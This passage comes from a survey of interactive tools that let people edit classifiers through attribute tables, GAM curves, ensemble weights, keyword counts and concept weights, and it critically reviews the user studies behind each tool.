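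The tool uses a map of the seen animals because photographs have no attribute values here, so an error can't be split into one term per attribute. For each animal, an outline encloses most of its photographs, a black dot marks their average position, and a yellow dot marks the position predicted from the attribute table. A line joins the two dots, and the analyst tries to bring them together.

Two animals with identical rows in the attribute table share a single yellow dot on the map, so the analyst needs an attribute that separates them. If two animals' yellow dots each lie inside the other animal's outline, the table may contain a mistake. If the outlines largely overlap, the network's features don't separate the animals well, and Jia and colleagues recommend improving the features first. A long line between two dots is a reason to look more closely, but its length isn't a reliable measurement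 because the map uses t-SNE.

The tool suggests what to add next by asking for the most visible difference between two animals. It starts with the two that are least similar according to the network, because an easy question is a better start. Later it picks animals that the classifier often confuses, giving priority to those with identical rows in the attribute table, and rules out attributes that already separate them.

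Jia and colleagues demonstrate this with a hypothetical data scientist, Bob. The first question is about an otter and a horse, and Bob chooses the attribute "water". The tool then proposes a label for every other seen animal by drawing a boundary between the otter and the horse in the feature space. Bob marks the bat, mole, hamster and mouse as land animals, and the tool redraws the boundary. When he marks the polar bear as a water animal, the tool suggests the same label for the grizzly bear, and Bob rejects the suggestion. Finally, he labels the ten unseen animals, marking the hippopotamus, humpback whale and seal as water animals, and the classifier retrains with the new column.

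The disagreement over the grizzly bear illustrates how an attribute can be true of an animal and still be hard to learn from its photographs. The tool's suggestion is based on appearance, and the network presumably represents the two bears similarly, whereas Bob used what he knows about bears. His table may be more accurate, but the regression now has to connect "water" with whatever visibly distinguishes a polar bear from a grizzly, which may well be colour.

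### Fifteen attributes against eighty-five

Bob's final table has 15 attributes. With it, the classifier recognized 71.0% of the unseen animals, compared with 57.1% for the same kind of classifier with the standard 85 attributes. On the seen animals, accuracy was 79.6% with Bob's table and 89.1% with the standard one.

Accuracy on seen animals fell by 9.5 points, a large drop for a result that Jia and colleagues call "comparable". They used the older split, which has 30,337 photographs of seen animals and 6,985 of unseen ones. If the percentages are shares of photographs, Bob's table causes about 2,870 more errors on seen animals and prevents about 970 on unseen ones. The exchange may still be worthwhile, because there are enough labelled photographs of the seen animals for an ordinary classifier to handle them. The loss matters more if one program has to choose among all 50 animals. These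 figures don't cover that case, because when Jia and colleagues tested the classifier on unseen animals, it chose only among those.

Part of the gain may come from the table's smaller size rather than from Bob's choices. The program learns its regressions from only 40 animals. A linear regression with 85 inputs can usually fit 40 points perfectly, including their accidental features, while one with 15 inputs usually can't. EXEM's regressions are not simple linear fits, but extra inputs make them more prone to overfitting too. A smaller table should therefore do worse on the animals used in training and could well do better on new ones, as happened here. The fairer comparison for Bob's table is with 15 attributes picked at random from the standard list, which Jia and colleagues include in their user study.

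The baseline may also be weaker than necessary. Jia and colleagues describe the standard table as 85 binary attributes, but the animal collection also has a version with graded values, which Xian and colleagues chose because earlier work had found them stronger.

Six of the ten unseen animals in this split also appear in ImageNet. *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) notes that almost all earlier work had used such splits despite the possible overlap. The features already separate those six animals well, which helps both tables, so the overlap doesn't by itself explain why Bob's did better. His advantage might be smaller or larger on animals the network had never seen, and finding out would require a test on the newer split.

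### The study with 26 participants

Jia and colleagues also asked 26 university students to build tables of 15 attributes. Each student worked with a collection of 50 mammals and a collection of 50 bird species on separate days, and had guidance for only one collection. The unguided tool showed only the table and a chart of the classifier's accuracy. The researchers then tested the finished tables with five zero-shot methods, including EXEM.

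Guidance raised accuracy on the unseen classes by an average of 4.96 points for mammals and 4.13 points for birds. It also saved about 14 seconds per attribute, a modest saving in a task that took 30 to 45 minutes. Without guidance, the students did about as well as a program that picked 15 attributes at random from the standard table. People had compiled that table with some care, so this result doesn't mean the students described the animals at random.

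The study is better evidence than Bob's case, because the participants hadn't designed the tool and the comparison tables were the same size. Still, each comparison is between two groups of 13 students, and Jia and colleagues report no significance test. With ten unseen mammals, an average gain of five points could come from accuracy on one animal rising from 50% to 100%. The guided tool also offered questions, a map and suggested labels together, so the study can't show which helped.

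Two features of the guided tool would not always be available in practice. It could show students photographs of the unseen animals as they labelled them. Like the unguided tool, it also displayed the accuracy on the unseen classes after every new attribute, so students could keep whatever raised it. The students did watch this figure, and one participant working without guidance complained that "the test accuracy does not change much and even decreases".

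The students chose their edits using the test data, which probably makes all their absolute scores somewhat too high. It is less clear that this explains why guidance helped. The unguided students saw the same chart and still did no better than random attributes, so watching the score can't have been enough on its own. But the guided students may have made better use of the chart, since the map and the questions gave them more ideas to try. A new study could settle this by hiding the chart from both groups and testing the tables only once they were finished.

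Eighteen of the 26 participants found the guided tool easy to understand and use. When asked for the most visible difference between an otter and a beaver, one participant knew that the animals were different but couldn't find a word for the difference. This problem is hard to fix by changing the tool's design.

### Starting from what the program can separate

*Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes* (Parikh and Grauman, 2011) describes an earlier system in which the program first finds a way to divide the photographs and then asks a person whether the division has a name. In Semantic Navigator, the person thinks of an attribute first and the program has to learn it.

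The program uses the confusion matrix to find a group of classes that the classifier often mixes up. Within that group, it searches for the boundary in feature space that divides the photographs most clearly while keeping most photographs of each class on the same side. It then shows the person 45 photographs, ordered from one side of the boundary to the other. If the person sees that, say, the skies get cloudier, they type "cloudiness", and the program adds the attribute and retrains the classifier. Otherwise, they reject the division and the program tries another.

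Many of the divisions that help a classifier mean nothing to people, so showing people all of them would waste a lot of time. Parikh and Grauman's program learns from earlier answers which kinds of divisions people tend to name, and skips the ones they probably won't. In their experiments, this led to more named attributes and higher accuracy than choosing divisions only by how well they separated the classes.

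The program can already detect an attribute found this way, but the attribute's name can be misleading. Parikh and Grauman argue that people needn't agree on what to call a division. This is reasonable when the program has photographs of every class and can apply the boundary to them directly, but for an unseen class, somebody has to fill in the table from the name alone. If someone has named a boundary "cloudiness" when it really separates bright pictures from dark ones, the entries for new kinds of scenes will be wrong, even if they look sensible.

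In *An Interactive Class Attribute Construction Method For Zero-shot Image Classification*, Liu, Xu and colleagues start with concepts that a deep neural network has learned. Their program extracts candidate attributes from the training images, and linked displays help an expert judge each attribute's importance and fill in the values for unseen classes. They support the method with case analyses on standard data, but these do not show how it would compare with choosing attributes automatically.

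A person can also use attributes to correct a classifier without editing a table. In a system that Biswas and Parikh (2013) set out to improve, the classifier labels a photograph "forest" and the person answers that the scene is too open to be a forest. The program then uses every unlabelled photograph of a more open scene as an example of a scene that isn't a forest. One remark can produce many training examples, but many may be wrong if the program misjudges openness. Biswas and Parikh's version weights each example by how likely it is to be correct, and learns the attributes during training instead of relying on a fixed list. Because the correction becomes training data, rescaled network outputs can't simply cancel it the way they can cancel a lowered weight on "brown".

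## Changing feature and model weights in text, tabular and ensemble classifiers

After an analyst lowers the weight of "brown" in Sahoo and Berger's tool, the network trains again and may cancel the edit. This is less likely with other kinds of classifier. In some, the person changes a number in the finished model, so the new predictions can be calculated directly from it. In others, the program treats the change as extra evidence to learn from, and the person can't be sure what it will learn.

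### Redrawing the effect of one feature

A generalized additive model, or GAM, suits tabular data, such as patient records with one column per measurement. It adds up a separate contribution from each column:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here p is the predicted probability, say of dying from pneumonia, and the left side is its log odds. β₀ is a constant, and f_j is a curve that gives a score to each value of feature j. Every f_j would be a straight line in a linear classifier, but in a GAM the risk can, for example, rise steeply between ages 70 and 85 and then level off. The curve usually consists of many small steps.

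*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that plots these curves and lets the user redraw them. The user can select part of a curve and drag it, replace it with a straight line between its ends, flatten it or set it to zero. Another command makes the selected part rise steadily while changing it as little as possible.

Suppose a 102-year-old's age adds 0.2 to the log odds of death and everything else, including the constant, adds up to −0.4. The log odds are then −0.2, which is a 45% risk. If a doctor raises the age curve to 0.5 at 102, the log odds become +0.1 and the risk becomes 52.5%, which changes the prediction if the cut-off is 50%. This edit has no effect on a 60-year-old, whereas lowering an attribute weight scales the attribute's contribution for every input.

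The team's physicians had a reason to make an edit like this one, because in a GAM trained on the records of pneumonia patients, the predicted risk rose with age but dropped suddenly after 100, to about the level of someone 30 years younger. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the tool, reports that two other models trained on the same records had learned the same drop, but that it was harder to detect in them because they have no curves to inspect. The GAM was no less accurate than these models, with an AUC of 0.853 against 0.850 and 0.845.

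The team set the risk for the oldest patients equal to that of slightly younger ones. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool. The predictions for two survivors changed from correct to incorrect, and overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. That is exactly two patients in 5,000, so the edit apparently corrected no predictions. The team kept it anyway, because the drop might come from a handful of unusual patients, and the physicians feared the model would deprive very old people of care.

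Asthma shows more clearly why they might accept a loss of accuracy. The model associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatic patients sooner and more intensively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could then send home patients who would have survived because of that treatment. The team set the effect of asthma to zero.

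Held-out records from the same hospital can't settle whether this edit was right, because they show who died after receiving the usual care, while the doctors want to know who would be in danger without it. The right edit could therefore lower measured accuracy. But a wrong edit could lower it too, and the doctors could defend it in the same way, so they need other evidence, such as experiments on what causes the difference. Wang and colleagues make the same point about the age effect.

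Some edits also reflect a choice about which errors to prefer. In a second model, which predicts whether a child needs treatment for sepsis, the curve fell at very low blood pressures. The lowest readings were probably measurement errors, but the physician still raised the curve because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case. Wang and colleagues note that they might make the opposite edit to a model for prostate cancer, where false alarms do more harm.

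People can disagree about such choices even when they can see the curve. Seven data scientists tried the tool on a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan. The model gave a lower score to people with almost no debt, and five of the seven thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway. One wanted a steady relationship between debt and repayment, and the other didn't want to punish people for having no debt.

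Even in a GAM, an edit may leave part of a feature's effect in place. Both medical models also had ten terms for pairs of features. If one of those pairs includes asthma, setting asthma's own term to zero doesn't remove its effect through the pair.

### Weighting whole classifiers

EnsembleMatrix also applies an edit exactly as the user enters it, but the edit applies to a classifier rather than a feature. If s_m(x) is the list of class scores from classifier m and a_m is its weight, the combined scores are

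$$s(x) = \sum_m a_m\, s_m(x)$$

Suppose one classifier gives a handwritten 3 a score of 0.5 for "3" and 0.4 for "8", and another gives it 0.2 and 0.6. With equal weights of 0.5, "8" wins by 0.50 to 0.35, but with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, "3" wins by 0.47 to 0.42. No positive weights can correct an error if all the classifiers score the same wrong class above the true one, because the wrong class will also have the higher weighted sum.

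The user can change the weights by moving a point inside a polygon with one classifier at each corner. Placing the point at a corner gives all the weight to that corner's classifier, and placing it in the centre weights all the classifiers equally. The polygon covers only some of the possible combinations, so there are separate sliders for the rest. The confusion matrix changes as the user moves the point.

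A second control divides the classes into two groups and lets the user choose different weights for each. The program then compares only the classes within a group. This can help if one classifier is good at animals and another at vehicles, but an animal photograph that the program puts in the vehicle group will stay wrong whatever the user does next. The matrix shows these errors in separate blocks.

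Talbot and colleagues tested the tool on photographs of 101 kinds of object, with eight existing classifiers. The best individual classifiers for this collection were about 65% accurate. Five participants spent 10 to 30 minutes on the final task and built combinations that averaged 87.8% accuracy on unseen test photographs, about the same as the best published result. Of the automatic methods the researchers tried, a majority vote reached 72% and boosting, a standard way to combine classifiers, reached 73%.

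Changing the weights alone gave an average accuracy of 87.3%, so dividing the classes added only half a percentage point. Dividing them also risked overfitting. One of the participants with the highest accuracy on the training photographs had divided the classes too finely, and his classifier did less well on the test photographs.

This is good evidence that weighting the classifiers worked, but weaker evidence that a person had to choose the weights. A program could search for eight good weights using the same training photographs, and Talbot and colleagues concede that automation might suit this part better. But they argue that a person can move the point around and choose a region where accuracy stays high, rather than a narrow peak where accuracy may drop on new data. A program could be written to look for such a region too, so it would be useful to compare people with that program, but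 the study doesn't.

### Adding imaginary words to the training data

In EluciDebug, the program for sorting messages into folders, an edit mixes with what the classifier has learned from examples. Its naive Bayes model estimates the probability of word n in folder c as

$$P(w_n \mid c) = \frac{p_{nc} + F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

F_nc is the number of times the word occurs in that folder's training messages, and p_nc is a number of imaginary occurrences, normally 1. The sums run over all the words the classifier uses. When the user raises a word's bar, the program increases p_nc.

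Take a classifier with four words, whose training messages contain 96 occurrences of them in the hockey folder and 96 in the baseball folder. With one imaginary occurrence per word, both denominators are 100. "Canadian" really occurs three times in hockey and once in baseball, and "pitcher" never in hockey and three times in baseball. The user now raises the imaginary count of "canadian" in hockey from 1 to 9:

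| Word | Hockey before | Hockey after | Baseball | Hockey ÷ baseball before | Hockey ÷ baseball after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| canadian | 4/100 | 12/108 | 2/100 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| pitcher | 1/100 | 1/108 | 4/100 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

To classify a message, the program multiplies together the ratios for every occurrence of every word, then multiplies the result by the ratio of the folder sizes. If the folders are the same size, a message containing each of the two words once had odds of 2.0 × 0.25 = 0.5 for hockey before the edit, or a 33% probability. After the edit, the odds are about 1.29 and the probability is 56%, so the program now classifies the message as hockey.

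These ratios determine each word's size in the display, and the word's colour shows which folder it favours. Below the words, a bar chart compares the folder sizes, and the last part combines the word evidence and folder sizes into the classifier's confidence. To keep the explanation short, the program starts with only ten words, chosen for how well they separate the folders.

More training data would normally weaken the user's edit. If the hockey folder grew tenfold, with 30 real occurrences of "canadian" among 960, nine imaginary ones out of 12 for the whole folder would give a probability of only 39/972, or 4%, instead of 11%. EluciDebug therefore raises the imaginary counts in proportion to the real ones, here to 90 for "canadian" and 120 for the whole folder, which gives (90 + 30)/(120 + 960), again 11%. The edit keeps its strength even if it is mistaken, however many messages contradict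 it.

Kulesza and colleagues tested the program with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. For half an hour, 40 used EluciDebug to separate messages about hockey and baseball, while the other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls and could only label messages. Afterwards, the EluciDebug group scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the classifier works, 52% more than the other group's 10.4. The groups differed mainly on words with no obvious connection to the topic. Most people in both groups failed every question about the effect of folder sizes, although the EluciDebug group had a chart of them on screen.

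The researchers measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of a folder's messages that the classifier finds with the share of messages it puts in that folder that belong there. Each action in EluciDebug (labelling a message or adding, removing or adjusting a word) raised F1 by 0.34 percentage points on average, compared with 0.16 for the other group. The claim that people corrected mistakes up to twice as efficiently is based on this difference.

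Final accuracy also differed, but the better group depended on which words the classifier used:

| Words used by the classifier | EluciDebug group | Labels-only group |
|---|---|---|
| The limited set used during the session | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| All words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The labels-only group did better with all words because its members had labelled 182 messages on average, against 47 in the EluciDebug group. This comparison used only people's labels and ignored their changes to words. An ordinary classifier trained with all words on the EluciDebug group's labels reached 0.87, slightly more than the 0.85 that the same people reached with their edited words. Each person had made about 61 changes to words, which on average brought no improvement over using every word.

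The word controls can still be useful. The explanations may have helped people choose which messages to label, and a classifier with a few dozen words is easier to understand than one with thousands. The experiment didn't test a classifier that combined all the words with people's word weights, which might have done better still. But its results support editing words mainly where labels are scarce or where people need to understand and control the result.

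### Turning advice into training examples

An earlier email program used keyword weights less directly. In *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008) first tried turning users' corrections into constraints that a naive Bayes classifier had to satisfy. This either barely improved accuracy or reduced it, because the classifier sometimes already satisfied the constraints and sometimes could satisfy them only with poor settings for everything else.

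Their next method uses the keywords to choose new training messages. The user gives a keyword a weight of up to 2 for a particular folder. For each unlabelled message, the program totals the weights of the message's keywords for each folder and calculates the gap between the two highest totals. It then takes the ten messages with the largest gaps, labels each with its highest-scoring folder, adds them to the training data and retrains the classifier.

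Suppose "bankrupt" has a weight of 2.0 and "court" 0.8 for the bankruptcy folder, and "resume" has a weight of 1.6 for the job applications folder. A message with "bankrupt" and "court" scores 2.8 higher for bankruptcy than for job applications, so the program will probably choose it. A message with "bankrupt" and "resume" scores only 0.4 higher. If the chosen message also mentions Friday's meeting, the classifier learns to treat "Friday" and "meeting" as signs of bankruptcy, which the user never suggested.

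In the experiment, people sorted emails from the energy company Enron into five folders. The classifier began with 50 labelled messages. Stumpf and colleagues analysed logs from 30 participants and tested the resulting classifiers on other messages. For 18 of the 30 participants (60%), adding their keyword changes made the classifier more accurate than using their folder labels alone. If the changes were as likely to harm as to help, a result at least this good would occur about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a benefit. The effects on individual classifiers ranged from a loss of 47% to a gain of 45%.

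One reason is that a classifier with so few examples was unstable. After receiving 50 messages, one participant's classifier recognized many of the messages in the Systems folder, but after one more it recognized almost none. The interface marked every changed prediction in red, and 12 of the 43 participants complained that small edits changed too much. One wrote: "A small change swung most of the inbox emails to a given folder." Another 16 complained that the program learned too little from what they told it.

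Both complaints make sense for a method that turns weights into examples. A small change in a keyword's weight can leave the ten chosen messages the same, so the classifier doesn't change, or it can replace several of them, and then every word in the new messages affects the classifier.

The same approach can work with a classifier that has no readable weights at all. Lee, Downey and colleagues (2020), in *LIMEADE*, start from a simple model that imitates the opaque one and explains its predictions in terms people can understand, such as words or regions of a photograph. The user marks one of these as evidence for or against the class. The program finds or creates examples that contain it, labels them accordingly and retrains the opaque model. For a model that learns by minimizing a loss ℓ, which measures how wrong its predictions are, this amounts to minimizing

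$$\sum_{i} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{j} w_j\, \ell(f(\tilde{x}_j), a)$$

The first sum covers the real labelled examples, and the second covers the pseudo-examples x̃_j, which all receive the same label a, +1 or −1 depending on the user's advice. In the general method, the weight w_j is larger for pseudo-examples that resemble the example the user was looking at, because advice can be right in one context and wrong in another. For example, "BERT" is a language model in a computing paper but a gene in some biology papers.

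In one example, the classifier mistakes a skier for a skateboarder, partly because of the helmet. The user marks the skis as evidence against skateboarding, and the program looks for 50 photographs with similar regions and labels them "not skateboarding". Some of those labels may be wrong, because a region can look like skis without containing any.

Lee and colleagues tested this with 20 image classifiers, such as one for giraffes, and simulated the advice with existing outlines of the objects. The classifiers averaged 66.8% accuracy when they started from one photograph with the object and one without. Labelling another pair raised this by 8.2 points, while advice about such a pair raised it by 9.3. When the classifiers started with ten labelled examples, advice added 0.6 points and more labels added 0.9.

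Even the small advantage at the start may come from extra data rather than from the advice, because the pseudo-examples brought in dozens of unlabelled photographs that the comparison method didn't use. One could test this by retrieving photographs similar to the whole picture, without advice about regions, and labelling those instead.

The other test used a service that recommends research papers, where people could ask for more or less of a topic. All 21 participants said this gave them more control than rating papers alone, but they did not rate the recommended papers significantly higher. Lee and colleagues did find a gain in data from other users, though it shrank as the number of rated papers grew. They also cite earlier experiments in which editing features lowered accuracy.

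The researchers also noticed that advice given through explanations can make later explanations repetitive. If a user asks for more papers about fairness, the explanations for those papers list "fairness" again, leaving less room for other topics the user might want to adjust. The researchers changed the program to vary the topics it displays, although the explanations now sometimes omit the topics that mattered most.

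### Inferring weights from dragged points

Some tools infer a model's settings from a person's interactions with the visualization, instead of asking for weights or advice about features. *Eliciting Model Steering Interactions from Users via Data and Visual Design Probes* (Crisan, Shang and Brochu, 2023) contrasts these tools with sliders and number boxes, which can overwhelm people.

Brown, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Dis-Function*, do this for distances between examples. Their tool draws a map of the data, and the user drags points closer together if they belong together. The program then looks for feature weights that would produce the requested distances. It measures the distance between examples i and j as

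$$D(x_i, x_j) = \sum_k \theta_k (x_{ik} - x_{jk})^2$$

where θ_k is the weight of feature k. After the user has moved some points, the program chooses the new weights to minimize

$$\sum_{i<j} L_{ij}\left(D_{\text{new}}(x_i, x_j) - U_{ij}\, D_{\text{old}}(x_i, x_j)\right)^2$$

U_ij is the ratio of the new distance on the screen to the old one, or 1 for pairs the user didn't adjust. L_ij gives the adjusted pairs extra influence, because otherwise the thousands of other pairs would outweigh them.

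If two wines differ by 0.1 in alcohol and 0.8 in colour, and both features have a weight of 0.5, their distance D is 0.325. When the user drags the wines to half that distance, the new target is about 0.163. The program could reach it by reducing either weight or both. If another pair differs only in alcohol and the user left it alone, the weight of alcohol should stay at 0.5, and the program can lower the weight of colour to about 0.25. However, the user never mentioned colour and may have had some other reason to move the wines closer together.

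A classifier can use these distances by giving each example the most common class among its nearest neighbours. Ten people tried the tool on data about 178 wines from three classes, to which the researchers had added ten features of random noise. After 4 to 12 rounds, everyone's weights for the noise features had fallen. Accuracy rose to between 92% and 98%, from 89% to 91% with equal weights, depending on the number of neighbours.

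The researchers had coloured the wines by class and told participants to move wines of the same colour together, to give them the knowledge of an expert. They then measured accuracy on the same wines. They left out each wine when finding its neighbours, but this was not a held-out test because the participants had already used that wine's class to adjust the weights. The experiment shows that dragging points can produce sensible weights, but not how well those weights would classify new wines, or whether a person would do better than a program that learns the weights directly from the class labels.

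*Interactive Optimization for Steering Machine Classification* presents ManiMatrix, a tool in which the user adjusts the confusion matrix directly and the program reclassifies the examples to match. The user states which errors to reduce and leaves the settings to the program, rather than changing weights and watching the errors as in EnsembleMatrix.

### Side effects and the next round of training

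These tools differ in how literally they apply an edit, how much of its effect the user can see, and what happens when the classifier trains again:

| Tool | Effect of the edit | What the user sees at once | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM Changer | Exact | Accuracy overall and for chosen groups | Lost unless someone repeats it |
| EnsembleMatrix | Exact | New confusion matrix | Weights stay but may no longer suit the classifiers |
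| EluciDebug | Exact change to the word counts | Changed predictions and confidence | Stays in proportion to the data |
| Stumpf and colleagues' email program | Hint | Changed predictions in red | Keywords stay, but the program may choose other messages |
| LIMEADE | Hint | New recommendations | Pseudo-examples stay but lose influence |
| Dis-Function | Hint | New map and feature weights | Weights stay until the user moves more points |

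GAM Changer shows the side effects of an edit most fully. It can show accuracy for all patients, for only those whose scores the edit changes, or for a subgroup such as women. Measuring accuracy for only the affected patients is useful because an edit to a few steps of one curve barely changes overall accuracy. Another panel compares the affected patients with all patients. For the edit to the age curve, it showed that women were overrepresented among those affected, as one would expect among people over 100.

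The user has to supply labelled examples for these figures, and in both medical cases the team used a sample of the training data. A sample is enough to spot a harmful edit, but someone who keeps adjusting a curve until the accuracy rises may be fitting the model to those particular patients. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can't prevent this.

A live display can also be hard to read. EnsembleMatrix reorders the classes to group those that the classifier confuses with one another, so the rows and columns can move whenever the user changes a weight. Some participants compared two matrices without realizing that the classes were in different orders.

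The edits that change a model exactly as intended are often the ones most easily lost when it is retrained. A GAM retrained on the same hospital records will again learn the drop in risk after age 100 and the apparent benefit of asthma, because both are still in the data. GAM Changer saves a history of the edits and the reasons for them, which helps someone make them again. One of the seven data scientists had already automated such edits at work, with a program that smoothed the curves and enforced steady increases or decreases after training.

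Pseudo-examples persist because they become part of the training data, but their influence shrinks as the rest of the data grows. In the service that recommends papers, one piece of advice about a topic counts as much as one rated paper, so it can change the recommendations considerably for someone who has rated three papers but will make little difference to someone who has rated 300. EluciDebug's rule for raising the imaginary counts avoids this loss of influence, but it also preserves users' mistakes.

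When a feature's effect looked wrong, one of the data scientists deleted the feature from the data before training a new model. A model trained this way can still recover some of the deleted effect from related features, so deleting a feature is not necessarily more permanent than setting its curve to zero. If a hospital removes the asthma column but the records still list patients' inhalers, the model may learn that people with inhalers are less likely to die.

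## Editing neural networks through concepts that people can read

The physicians could edit the pneumonia model because each of its curves showed the effect of a named factor, such as age or asthma. The final layer of an image network also adds up contributions, but its inputs are hundreds or thousands of learned features that nobody has named. Researchers have made such layers readable by training the network to predict named concepts first, translating an existing network's features into concepts, or using so few features that people can study each one.

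### Giving the final layer readable inputs

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of concepts from the input and then uses only that list to choose its answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built one that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs, and another that identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The bird model's last step is linear, so in the formula Wf(x) + b, f(x) is now a list of concept values, and each entry of W is the weight of one concept for one species.

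Unlike the zero-shot classifiers, this model needs photographs of every class, and someone has to label the concepts in the training data. The bottleneck can also reduce accuracy. The bird model misclassified 24.0% of test photographs when its two steps were trained separately and 19.9% when they were trained together, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary one.

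Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid most of the labelling by starting from a finished network. For each concept, they take 50 pairs of images with and without it and find the direction v in the network's feature space that best separates them. If h(x) is the network's original list of features, the concept's value for a new image is

$$\frac{h(x) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

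A new linear layer then learns to classify images from these values. With CLIP, the program doesn't need the example images because it can use the model's vector for a phrase such as "stripes" as v.

How much this reduces accuracy depends on the concepts. With eight medical concepts, a skin-lesion classifier's AUC fell only from 0.963 to 0.947. With 170 general visual concepts, accuracy on a collection of 100 everyday classes fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. A hybrid version raises this to 68.0% by adding a second linear layer that takes the original features directly as input, but a person editing the concept weights can't see what passes through that layer.

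To reduce the number of unnamed features, Wong and colleagues make the final layer sparse by penalizing the absolute size of its weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2% on ImageNet and from 83.3% to 77.4% on a dataset of ten kinds of scene.

Sparsity matters for editing because an ordinary final layer has many substitutes for any feature. When the researchers removed each ImageNet class's ten most heavily weighted features, the ordinary layer still classified 55.2% of images correctly, while the sparse one dropped to 10.8%. People also understood the sparse layer better. Paid annotators saw pictures of five features, with their weights but not the class name, and picked which of three photographs the network would rate highest for that class. They chose correctly 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the ordinary one, close to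 the 33.3% expected from guessing.

### Correcting a value or changing a weight

A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the X-ray can correct the value of the bone spur concept. The model then grades the knee again, and only that patient is affected. If the model gives bone spurs too much importance, the radiologist has to change a weight, which affects every patient.

Koh and colleagues tested correcting concept values by replacing the model's predictions with the labels in the data set. Correcting two of the ten signs reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. A busy radiologist might achieve less, because the program supplied correct answers every time. Corrections slightly increased the error in one model whose training had put too little emphasis on predicting the concepts accurately. The researchers couldn't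 explain why corrections helped less when the last step was linear, which is a drawback because a linear step is the easiest kind for a person to edit.

To see what a weight edit does, take an invented classifier that distinguishes keyboards from beds. Every keyboard in its training photographs had a cat on it. The keyboard score uses a weight of 1.0 on "keys", 1.5 on "cat" and 0 on "whiskers", and the bed score depends on other concepts. An analyst sets the weight of "cat" in the keyboard score to zero:

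| Photograph | Keys | Cat | Whiskers | Bed score | Keyboard score before | "Cat" at zero | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat on a keyboard | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| keyboard alone | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| cat on a bed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.45 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| cat covering a keyboard | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.55 | 0.20 | 1.40 |

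The edit immediately fixes the predictions for the lone keyboard and the cat on a bed, but breaks the one for the keyboard under the cat. The lone keyboard benefits only because its "cat" value is negative. A value of zero would leave its keyboard score unchanged, and a slightly positive value would lower it.

Suppose the final layer is then retrained on the old photographs, with the weight of "cat" fixed at zero. In those photographs, "whiskers" provides nearly the same information as "cat". If training gives "whiskers" a weight of 1.5, all four predictions return to what they were before the edit. Training can't cancel the edit by enlarging the concept values, because they are fixed, but it can replace "cat" with another concept, just as inhalers could replace asthma.

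### Thirty people removing concepts

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested such edits in settings where the misleading concept was known. In one, every training photograph of a table also showed a dog, and the test photographs of tables did not. They compared setting the weight of "dog" to zero in the table score with two alternatives. One also enlarges the remaining positive weights for that class until their sum is what it was before. The other fine-tunes the model, which means training it further, on photographs from the test setting. Average accuracy over ten such cases was:

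| Model | Unedited | Weight set to zero | Zero and rescaled | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| Hybrid | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Setting the weight to zero helped little on average and lowered accuracy in three of the ten cases for the concepts-only model. This makes sense if many test images had a small positive value for the removed concept. Rescaling makes up for the lost score. In the keyboard example, it would raise the weight of "keys" from 1.0 to 2.5, and the model would classify all four photographs correctly.

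But rescaling also raises the keyboard score of anything else with keys. The individual results are all multiples of 1/50, 1/39 or 1/36, so they apparently measure accuracy only on the affected class. Predicting that class more often for all images would therefore improve them too. The hybrid model's smaller gain is easier to interpret, because its second layer can still respond to the dog.

In the main study, 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers had to find the misleading concepts themselves. Each worked through nine cases. The screen showed the five classes and the ten concepts with the largest weights for one of them, and the person ticked the ones to remove. On average they removed 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class, in photographs without the misleading object, was:

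| Model | Unedited | Random removal | People's removal | Best removal found by a program | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 62.0% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| Hybrid | 64.2% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 85.6% |

All 30 participants improved their models on average, though only eight did so in every case. Their edits used no images from the test setting and achieved about half the gain from fine-tuning. The design was also stronger than in Jia and colleagues' study, where students watched the test accuracy as they worked. Here participants saw no accuracy figures until they had finished, and removing the same number of concepts at random made the models worse, so the choice of concepts mattered.

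The edits reduced accuracy on the other classes only slightly. In the keyboard case, people's edits to the hybrid model raised accuracy on keyboards from 52.0% to 78.8% and overall accuracy from 76.4% to 81.1%. If the five classes were equally large, the keyboard gain alone would have added 5.4 points to overall accuracy, so the other four classes would have lost an average of about 0.8 points.

The test had no keyboards with cats, so it is unknown how much, if at all, the edits worsened the model's performance on them. Every case also contained a planted misleading object, and people were told to remove concepts that might hinder the model. The study therefore doesn't show how often people would damage a model that had nothing wrong with it.

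### When another concept takes over

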